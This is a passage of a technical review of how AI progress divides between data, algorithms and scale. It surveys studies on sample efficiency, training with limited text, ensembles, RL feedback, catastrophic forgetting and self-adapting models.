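*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested how much of the gain came from data by using old recipes to train models again. The study used one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and cover the network design, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the training settings. The first corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

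Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They trained each point on their scaling curves at least three times with different random starting values, and at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP they trained all 49 combinations once. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing losses would have been misleading, because a model does best on text that resembles its own training data.

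The multiplier is 10^19 FLOP divided by the smallest budget at which a newer version matched the score that the 2019 version reached with 10^19 FLOP. Six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, or a factor of 1.51 per year, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7, or 1.24 per year.

Changing both the model and the data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. If the two separate gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44. Patel and Han call the improvements mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores across the grid. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a great deal. The conclusion that data mattered more is therefore safer than the exact ratio.

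The choice of benchmark also affected the result. The Pile, a deliberately varied corpus that includes code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than OpenWebText. Most of that variety is little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, but The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

Patel and Han give several reasons why data might matter less at the frontier, where a run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten million times as much compute as their largest. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, while a large model can learn from the good parts of a corpus even if much of the rest is mediocre. Strict filtering might also leave a frontier developer with so little text that it has to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which in practice works worse than training on a larger corpus of lower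 average quality. Companies make this shortage worse by training frontier models on up to a hundred times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

They also think the experiment underestimates the value of research on model design, much of which makes large runs possible. When developers scale up, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and some operations become far too slow. A change that prevents a failure at 10^25 FLOP may save no compute at 10^19, so the experiment doesn't count its benefit. The experiment also left out better tokenizers and most of the benefits of longer contexts, and it tuned little besides the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

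Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, which other models generate, or text written by paid experts. Most of their corpora are selections from the same web scrape, Common Crawl. If the gains came mainly from choosing better pages from a fixed stock, they can't continue forever. Given all these omissions, it isn't surprising that 1.57 times a year is well below the threefold estimate from 2024.

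*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) reaches a similar split from a single comparison. Nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software that uses the hardware more fully. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they are only a consistency check, but they show that a saving this large could arise without an enormous improvement in algorithms.

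### Old inventions that gained value with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They began with a small transformer and swapped its modern components for older ones, such as an earlier way of encoding each word's position. Most of the modern components improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network commonly used for language before 2017. All the improvements together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, raised efficiency by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

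This was far less than 22,000-fold, which they give as the 2024 estimate of the gain between 2012 and 2023. To look for the rest of the gain, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly the loss of each fell with compute. The reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is training compute.

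The effect of this small difference between the exponents grows with compute. If one sets the two losses equal and solves for compute, the transformer's multiplier grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles its advantage. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Transformer improvements after 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

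One other change they found to matter more at scale is the switch from Kaplan's 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget to Chinchilla's. Kaplan's rule wastes little compute in small runs but a larger share of bigger budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a factor of 352, correcting the budget rule gave 3.7, and everything else they counted gave 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year over eleven years. The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20.

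The extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers. These two changes accounted for most of the measured gain in all of these checks, so that conclusion deserves more confidence than the figure of 3,360.

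The study provides little evidence about data, because it has no experiments on datasets and measures loss on one fixed corpus. Its coverage also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Its findings are compatible with those of Patel and Han, whose experiment began in 2019, so it could not capture the switch to transformers. Both studies found that the many smaller changes to transformers brought modest savings in small runs.

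### Why ideas and scale are hard to separate

Byrnes gives an example of how scale-dependence distorts estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody invents a new algorithm in between. The usual statistical method would still show a further tenfold gain from algorithms, or almost 40% a year.

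The estimated growth in efficiency also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but a developer who already uses transformers needs the second figure to judge whether the methods are still improving.

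This makes it impossible to divide past progress neatly between ideas and scale. Researchers had to invent the transformer, which was already a big improvement at 2017 compute levels. Its advantage then grew severalfold because companies spent more on training. The invention and the extra compute would each have achieved much less without the other. A statistician can assign the joint gain to either one, or split it in half, but there is no basis in the data for choosing among these options.

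Measuring often reduces this problem. If a company compares each new recipe with the one it used a few months earlier, at its current scale, its estimate of progress doesn't include the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress this way. If Kaplan's statement is based on such comparisons, this objection applies less to it than to the public estimates.

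Scale-dependence also explains less of the most recent progress. As Ho noted in his February 2026 Epoch AI essay, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so old inventions can't have gained much value from scaling in that time. He thinks better data is the more likely cause. None of the estimates covers the period since then, which includes the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain measured.

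The evidence for Sutskever's argument is mixed. It supports his view that a rare new idea can matter more than years of small refinements, but it also makes Patel's question about how a company with limited compute would recognize the next transformer more important. A method whose advantage depends on scale may look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the method it should replace, so such a company could easily discard its best idea.

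## Experiments on learning more from the same data

Sutskever's best evidence that a better way of learning exists is how little data people need. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. At that rate, a twelve-year-old has heard 24 to 84 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for someone of college age, while Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is about 100,000 times his figure for a person, and 200 trillion is about a million times.

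Developers can't increase these amounts forever. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the world's public human text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% each year while companies' pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's rule, four times the compute requires twice the tokens, so a developer who followed it would have to double its training text every year.

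### Is the comparison with children fair?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap comes from comparing people who have prior knowledge with networks that have none. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent almost two decades learning how objects move and how other people tend to behave, whereas a new network starts with random weights. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), in which people played a simple platform game or versions that disguised it, for example by turning objects into plain blocks or covering the background with confusing textures. Hiding the main visual cues together raised the time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Much of the apparent fast learning in the ordinary game was knowledge the players already had.

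Children also take in sights, sounds and touch along with words. The essay suggests that, counted as tokens, this input would match or exceed a frontier model's training data. Patel estimates far less, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, and doubts that it matters much for general intelligence. Blind people miss most of this input and are just as intelligent. Deaf people who learn through signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop general intelligence.

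Evolution is the other obvious candidate for hidden training data. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. The genome is too small to contain a set of pretrained weights. It could contain a good learning procedure, but that is roughly what Sutskever thinks AI lacks.

Byrnes, whose views the essay criticizes, replied in the comments that the comparison holds even if the machine is also given years of learning before it starts to drive. He argues that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, let it spend the equivalent of eighteen years on videos, games and books, and then teach it to drive in thirty hours. If anyone could, he says, that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are missing but thinks model size is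 a large part of the problem, because a model that learned this way might not fit in a car's computer.

Larger models can learn more from the same data, but the scaling law limits how much size can help. Under the corrected law, Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 consists of 1.817 that no model can remove, 0.082 from the model's limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same total with a data term of 0.157. That takes about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, a reduction of a little over sevenfold. Patel gets roughly tenfold from the original constants. The law describes models that mostly see each token once, so it is a poor guide to training a huge model on scarce text, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for size to explain human data efficiency.

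*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compared children and language models exposed to similar amounts of language. Frank used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children were saying at different ages, and fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, each hour of speech adds equally to the odds, and doubling a child's age doubles them. The estimates for κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. Frank then trained copies of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and found that the same exponent for how the models learned each word was close to 1.

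Children get better at learning words as they go, but these models did not. Frank can't tell why from this evidence. One possible reason is that children's brains mature during these years. Another is that children use the words they know to work out new ones, which seems more useful for AI because a machine could in principle do this too. Parents' reports are also an indirect measure of word learning, since they partly reflect how well a child can speak.

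Models trained on only as much language as a child gets don't become fluent. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) relays Frank's remark to *MIT Technology Review* that if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator ...". In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of the speech around individual children improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but less on meaning and knowledge of the world. That fits the idea that children learn much of what words mean by looking. But sight can't explain the whole gap between children and models, because *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any test of grammar either, and grammar should depend less on sight.

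### Pretraining with little text and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer can train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and began with the standard recipe of training a larger model and going over the text several times.

This soon stopped working. After too many passes, a model overfits, meaning it memorizes details of the training text that don't help it predict new text, and its loss on new text rises. Larger models also overfit. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The standard recipe's best loss was about 3.75, and more compute could not improve it.

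The remedy was weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, so patterns that recur throughout the text survive better than accidents of a single page. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2 for their largest ones, about thirty times the usual value. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned, larger models were reliably better, and the loss followed

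L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term goes to zero and the loss approaches 3.43. Kim and colleagues judge a method by this limit, because a comparison at any particular budget would be arbitrary when compute is free. The limit is an extrapolation, but not a distant one: at 1.4 billion parameters, the formula is already within 0.04 of it. Repeating the experiment with different random starting values moved such limits by at most 0.02.

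They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Together, three models of 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single infinitely large model would reach. One explanation is that text usually contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while models that start from different random weights learn to use different ones. Large ensembles worked best when their members were slightly overfitted, with more passes over the data and less weight decay than is best for a single model. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of infinitely large models was 3.17.

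Kim and colleagues converted losses into amounts of data by measuring how the standard recipe improved with more text, then working out how much text the recipe would need to match each method.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data gain | Tokens the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong weight decay | 2.09 | 418 million |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay (estimated) | 2.29 | 458 million |
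| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | 3.75 | 750 million |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (estimated) | 5.17 | 1.03 billion |

The headline gain of 5.17 therefore means that 200 million tokens are as useful as about a billion, but only for a developer with infinite compute. The 3.75 gain is the safer number to remember because it describes an ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained.

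An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, which would be a serious problem for a company with many users. Distilling the ensemble into a single model removes most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The best single model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the new model 3.36. The new model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model, at an eighth of the ensemble's size.

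The best ensemble also did better on tests, beating the best model without strong weight decay by 9% on average across three sets of easy questions. Kim and colleagues did not test any models on these questions until the recipes were final. In an experiment on mathematical text, an ensemble that made several passes over 4 billion tokens beat the usual method trained on the full 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain. That baseline used the default settings published with the dataset, so some of the gain may come from the baseline being less carefully tuned.

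### Slowrun

In early 2026 the research company Q Labs turned this problem into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Contestants get 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss on new text. One track has almost no limit on compute. The name plays on "speedruns", in which contestants train a small model as fast as they can.

The first entry on 26 February, a single model with strong weight decay, had a loss of 3.402. An ensemble of eight such models reached 3.264 a day later. Contestants then improved the network's design, trained each new model in the ensemble partly to imitate the previous one, and ran some of the middle layers several times for each token. By 19 March the loss had fallen to 3.045, and Q Labs announced that ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens.

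This tenfold gain took a lot of compute. The record run used 16 graphics chips for about 44 hours. According to Q Labs, eight of those chips running for an hour supply 100 times the compute of a simple baseline that reads the text once, so the record run used roughly 9,000 times as much compute as the baseline.

In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised the gain to 12.9 in *q0* and found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during one long run and save a copy of the model at each low point. A high learning rate moves the model away from its current solution, so the copies differ enough to be worth combining. Each copy learns from the probabilities that the previous copy assigned to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that came next. They then use held-out text to decide how much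 weight each copy should get. The best combination for small ensembles included several copies that were individually mediocre but corrected the others' mistakes.

With this method, 56 passes over the text matched 256 passes with the earlier kind of ensemble. The full gain of 12.9 took 960 passes. At four passes, which is much closer to what would be practical for a large developer, saving extra copies lowered the loss only from 3.365 to 3.326. Mandal and colleagues did not distill their ensemble into one model, so every answer still requires running many copies.

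Progress from about fivefold to thirteenfold within a year is fast, although the two figures use different baselines and amounts of text. Byrnes would say that this progress has little bearing on the comparison with humans. His example is AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing itself 40 million times. If a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. A person replaying a memory is not hearing new words at the same time, and people do not go over their childhood 960 times. However, a gain from repetition is as useful as any other to a company that has run short of text and has compute to spare.

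### Diffusion models and generated text

Some researchers thought the left-to-right order of ordinary language models was part of the problem. A masked diffusion model instead hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and learns to fill them in from the rest. It hides different tokens on each pass, so the same passage gives it a different prediction task each time.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that ordinary autoregressive models did better at first but began to overfit with more passes over the same data, while diffusion models kept improving and overtook them. Diffusion models did better only above a certain amount of compute.

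In reply, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model with the strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, they trained models of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The method for scoring diffusion models gives only an upper bound on their loss, so the second result is best read as a tie. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that ordinary models can match it with similar techniques.

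Masking some tokens can still slightly improve an ordinary left-to-right model. Xu and colleagues trained one on normal text and also on copies of each passage with some tokens masked. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, a small gain given that each training step takes roughly twice as much computation.

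Another way to get more from a fixed stock of text is to have a model generate additional text. The model can write new pages or paraphrase existing ones, so that a later model trains on the same facts in different words. Kim and colleagues' distilled model is an example. They even found that a new 300-million-parameter model trained on text from another model of the same size could outperform it, reaching about the same loss as their limit for an infinitely large single model. Earlier researchers had warned that models deteriorate when trained on their own output, but keeping the original text in the training mixture seems to prevent this.

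However, if a model trained on 20 trillion tokens paraphrases a small corpus, it may add knowledge from outside that corpus. The apparent data efficiency of a student model trained on the paraphrases then depends partly on the 20 trillion tokens. The BabyLM competition has a sensible rule for this, under which generated text does not count toward the data limit if the model that wrote it learned only from the competition's own data. Kim and colleagues' experiments would satisfy this rule, but a company that uses its best model to rewrite the web would not.

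Paraphrasing also has diminishing returns. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated and paraphrased text, and estimated how much each derived token was worth compared with a fresh one. The value fell as they derived more tokens from the same corpus.

### Small models that solve puzzles

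Each ARC puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2025, two very small models did surprisingly well on these puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training puzzles, solved around 40% of the first ARC set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of the first set and 8% of the harder second set. Both models run a small network repeatedly over their own draft answer, correcting it each time.

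The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% on hidden puzzles when tested by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. An ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well in its place. Most of the performance came from the repeated correction and from training on the test puzzles' worked examples, in hundreds of recoloured and rotated versions. The rules allow this, but it means that the model learned particular puzzles more than general puzzle-solving, and that "1,000 examples" understates how much it saw. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that ARC also favours people, because the puzzles draw on human habits of seeing.

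The result shows that repeatedly revising a draft can replace a large number of parameters. It provides little evidence about language, where a model also needs a large store of facts.

### How much a pass-or-fail score can teach

RL has its own version of the data problem. A model may write 100,000 tokens in an attempt to fix a program, and the grader returns one word, pass or fail. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in that result, in bits, is

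H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of an attempt, pass or fail, gives an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, and only 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. At a pass rate of 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits, but it happens about once in a hundred attempts, and each failure gives almost nothing because it was expected. Developers therefore get about twelve times as much information per attempt from tasks that the model passes half the time as from tasks that it passes 1% of the time.

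By comparison, a model with Chinchilla's loss gets about 2.8 bits from each token it reads in pretraining. That gap somewhat overstates RL's disadvantage. The scaling law implies that about 2.6 of those bits are unpredictable detail that no model could use, whereas the RL score is about exactly what the developer wants the model to do.

Hard tasks also cause a more practical problem, because a model in RL must stumble on a correct answer before it can learn anything important, as Dwarkesh Patel stresses. At a pass rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that a hundred attempts include no success, and most of that compute is then wasted. In his essay on data, he argues that companies therefore pay hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples, since a model that has seen some will occasionally succeed. People who already know how to program can learn another language without anywhere near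 that many teachers.

A value function would address part of this. Suppose its estimate of the chance of success starts at 1%, rises to 30% when the model finds the faulty function, and falls to 5% when the model deletes the wrong line. The training algorithm can then reward the search and penalize the deletion, whereas with only a final score it would penalize both because the attempt failed.

The value function learns its estimates from the same scores, so it adds no new information about the task. But it can carry over lessons from thousands of earlier attempts, so the model doesn't have to rediscover that deleting that kind of line is a mistake. This agrees with Sutskever's remark that learning without a value function is possible but slower. If the value function's estimates are wrong, though, they will mislead the model at every step, and judging a half-finished proof or program may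 be almost as hard as finishing it.

Denser feedback adds information. Running a program against twenty separate tests can give up to 20 bits, but usually gives fewer because tests tend to fail together. A human reviewer who explains what went wrong gives far more. In on-policy distillation, another model grades every token that the learner writes, but that model must be stronger than the learner. In each case, it is hard to get feedback that is both detailed and right. Tests are much harder to write for a legal argument or a business plan than for software or mathematics.

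Patel doubts that companies need to solve this to make money. A training run that would be wasteful for one person can pay for itself when the resulting model handles billions of conversations. That argument works best for common tasks, and less well for a problem that arises once, in one company, and for which nobody can prepare thousands of practice versions.

### What happens at larger scale

Nobody outside the large companies knows whether the biggest gains would hold at frontier scale. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the gain stayed about the same. Their fitted curves for the different recipes have nearly equal exponents and limits, which would mean a constant gain at any amount of data. But 1.6 billion tokens is about a ten-thousandth of a 14-trillion-token corpus, and Q Labs says it is an open question how its methods behave at larger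 scale. Qin and colleagues are less optimistic because they found that compute becomes a worse substitute for data as models and datasets grow.

The compute required is a problem even if the gains persist. The largest models in Kim and colleagues' experiments had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, 14 trillion tokens would require a model with about 100 trillion parameters, some twenty times Patel's guess for current frontier models. Training one such model for eight passes would take nearly 7 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 600 times the 10^26 that Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, and an ensemble would need several. Simply repeating the data takes much less compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text.

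Changes to the network itself have worked in larger tests, but with smaller gains. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a modified version of Meta's Llama design with 8 billion parameters needed about 30% fewer training tokens to match the score that the ordinary version reached after a trillion tokens on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That run still used about 2,000 times less compute than 10^26 FLOP.

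Other designs mostly use extra compute to reduce the amount of data needed. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) runs its layers twice and needs 1.4 to 2.1 times fewer tokens than an ordinary model with 700 million parameters, but training takes twice as long. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) feeds some of the model's computation on one token into its computation on the next. At a fixed model size, this saves both tokens and compute. But if text is plentiful, spending the extra compute on a larger ordinary model works about as well, so developers have little reason to adopt such a design until text is scarce.

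Text is already scarce in many settings outside frontier model training. A company's internal documents, or all the text in a rare language or on a narrow branch of engineering, may amount to only a few hundred million tokens, about the scale of the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Q Labs. The gains don't need to hold at 14 trillion tokens to help a developer who wants a model to learn from such a collection, but the developer also has to add the new material without damaging what the model already knows.

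## Experiments on updating a model's weights without forgetting

A developer who wants a model to learn a company's documents can continue training it on them, which is called finetuning. In supervised finetuning, the most common kind, the model learns to reproduce example texts or answers. It usually learns some of the new material but gets worse at things it could do before. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and it still affects large language models.

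### Why new training damages old abilities

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. In task A, the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. After training on task A, both weights are 1, so the model gets task A right but answers 1 on task B.

The developer now trains the model on task B alone. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes each weight according to its effect on the error. The second weight has no effect on task B because its input is zero, so only w₁ changes, from 1 to 3. The model now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has gone from the correct 2 to 4. Weights of w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, but training on task B alone cannot lower w₂.

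There are three classic remedies for forgetting. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones, and in this case it would find the weights 3 and −1. It works well, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that a model has to rehearse more old material as it gains experience. Modern models also go through several stages of training, and a developer would have to replay data from all of them.

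Another remedy is to penalize changes to the weights. If the penalty for moving w₁ is the same as for an equally large error on task B, w₁ stops at 2 and the model is off by 1 on both tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) sets higher penalties for changing the weights that matter most to old tasks. This helps when the new task can use other weights, but in this example both tasks need w₁.

The last remedy is to give new tasks separate parameters. A third weight used only for task B could rise to 2, which would solve task B without affecting task A. But the model then has to identify which task it has been given, and it needs more parameters for each new task. LoRA, a popular and efficient way of finetuning, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The added weights usually also affect old tasks, so LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it, and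 it tends to learn less than full finetuning.

Large networks partly sort their inputs by task. In *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) use a simple model of this, with one "expert" for each task and a gate that divides every input between them. If the gate sends a fraction ε of a task B input to expert A, then training on task B pushes expert A's weights ε/(1 − ε) times as hard as expert B's. This ratio is 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.3. Training a model heavily on task A makes the gate favour expert A, so a finished reasoning model should be easier to damage than the pretrained model it came from.

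### Changing only a few hundred memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to separate parameters without telling the model which task it faces. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, a memory layer replaces one of the ordinary layers. It is a table with a million slots of trainable numbers. For each token, the network runs four searches, picks the 32 best-matching slots in each and blends their contents. Any one piece of knowledge therefore involves only a small part of the table.

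Finetuning all the slots that a new text uses still causes forgetting, because some of them do general work such as handling grammar. Sparse memory finetuning therefore scores each slot by how specific it is to the new text:

score = (the slot's share of lookups in the new text) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

B is the number of background batches of ordinary pretraining text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. The logarithm is about 6.9 if none of them use the slot and zero if all of them do, in which case the slot never changes. Search engines use the same kind of formula to find the words most characteristic of a document.

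Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using paraphrases of a single fact in each training step. With sparse memory finetuning, each step changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of other factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

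These percentages are falls from a low starting score. The ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions in runs with a learning rate too low to change anything, so an 89% fall took it to roughly 0.015. The optimizers also differed. Sparse memory finetuning used plain gradient descent, while the other methods used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. But the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW. When the other methods used plain gradient descent, they forgot less than with AdamW but also learned less.

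The original method needs a model that had memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them after pretraining and again finds little forgetting, while full finetuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. Both studies mainly tested facts, which may be the easiest case. A typical trivia fact involved only 100 to 500 memory slots, and 25 were sometimes enough to answer the question. A skill such as debugging may not be concentrated in so few.

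### Models that write their own training data

Preventing forgetting is of little use if the model doesn't learn the new material, and training on raw text can teach it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a short passage, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. Accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

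The SEAL method trains a model to write better study notes. The model reads a passage and writes several versions of the notes, called "self-edits", which in this case list the passage's implications. For each version, a separate copy of the model trains on the notes and takes a test on the passage. SEAL then trains the original model to write more notes like the ones that produced the best score. This is a form of RL in which the reward depends on how much the copy learned.

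| Training material | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on a single passage is too small to mean much. Its lead on 200 passages is more convincing, especially since GPT-4.1 was a much larger model. SEAL needed only two rounds of practice, with 50 passages in each, to reach these results.

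In another experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters chose its own training settings for simplified ARC puzzles, including whether to train on rotated or otherwise altered copies of the examples. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practised making these choices. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all eight with settings designed by people.

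SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test a single self-edit, and it needs a ready-made test for every passage it practises on. Self-edits have only covered training data and settings, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, which would bring SEAL close to agents that rewrite their own code.

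### Weights that change while the model reads

SEAL treats learning as a separate step, but other designs let some weights change while the model is in use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary transformer as having two extreme kinds of memory. Its attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones, take in new information at every token but lose it when the conversation ends. Its feedforward layers, which hold much of its long-term knowledge, never change after training. The researchers compare this to a form of amnesia in which people keep old memories but can't form new ones.

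The model Hope uses a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different speeds. A fast block adapts within a short stretch of text but soon overwrites what it learned. A slow block updates less often and keeps information longer, so the model can partly recover information that a fast block has lost. The full version of Hope also has a component that learns how to update itself, including how large each change should be.

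The most relevant test required the model to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context. Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama models to the new design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. An ordinary model translated much worse when it had to learn both languages in sequence than when it had to learn only one. Each additional memory level in Hope reduced this decline, and with three, Hope almost matched the ordinary model's performance on a single language.

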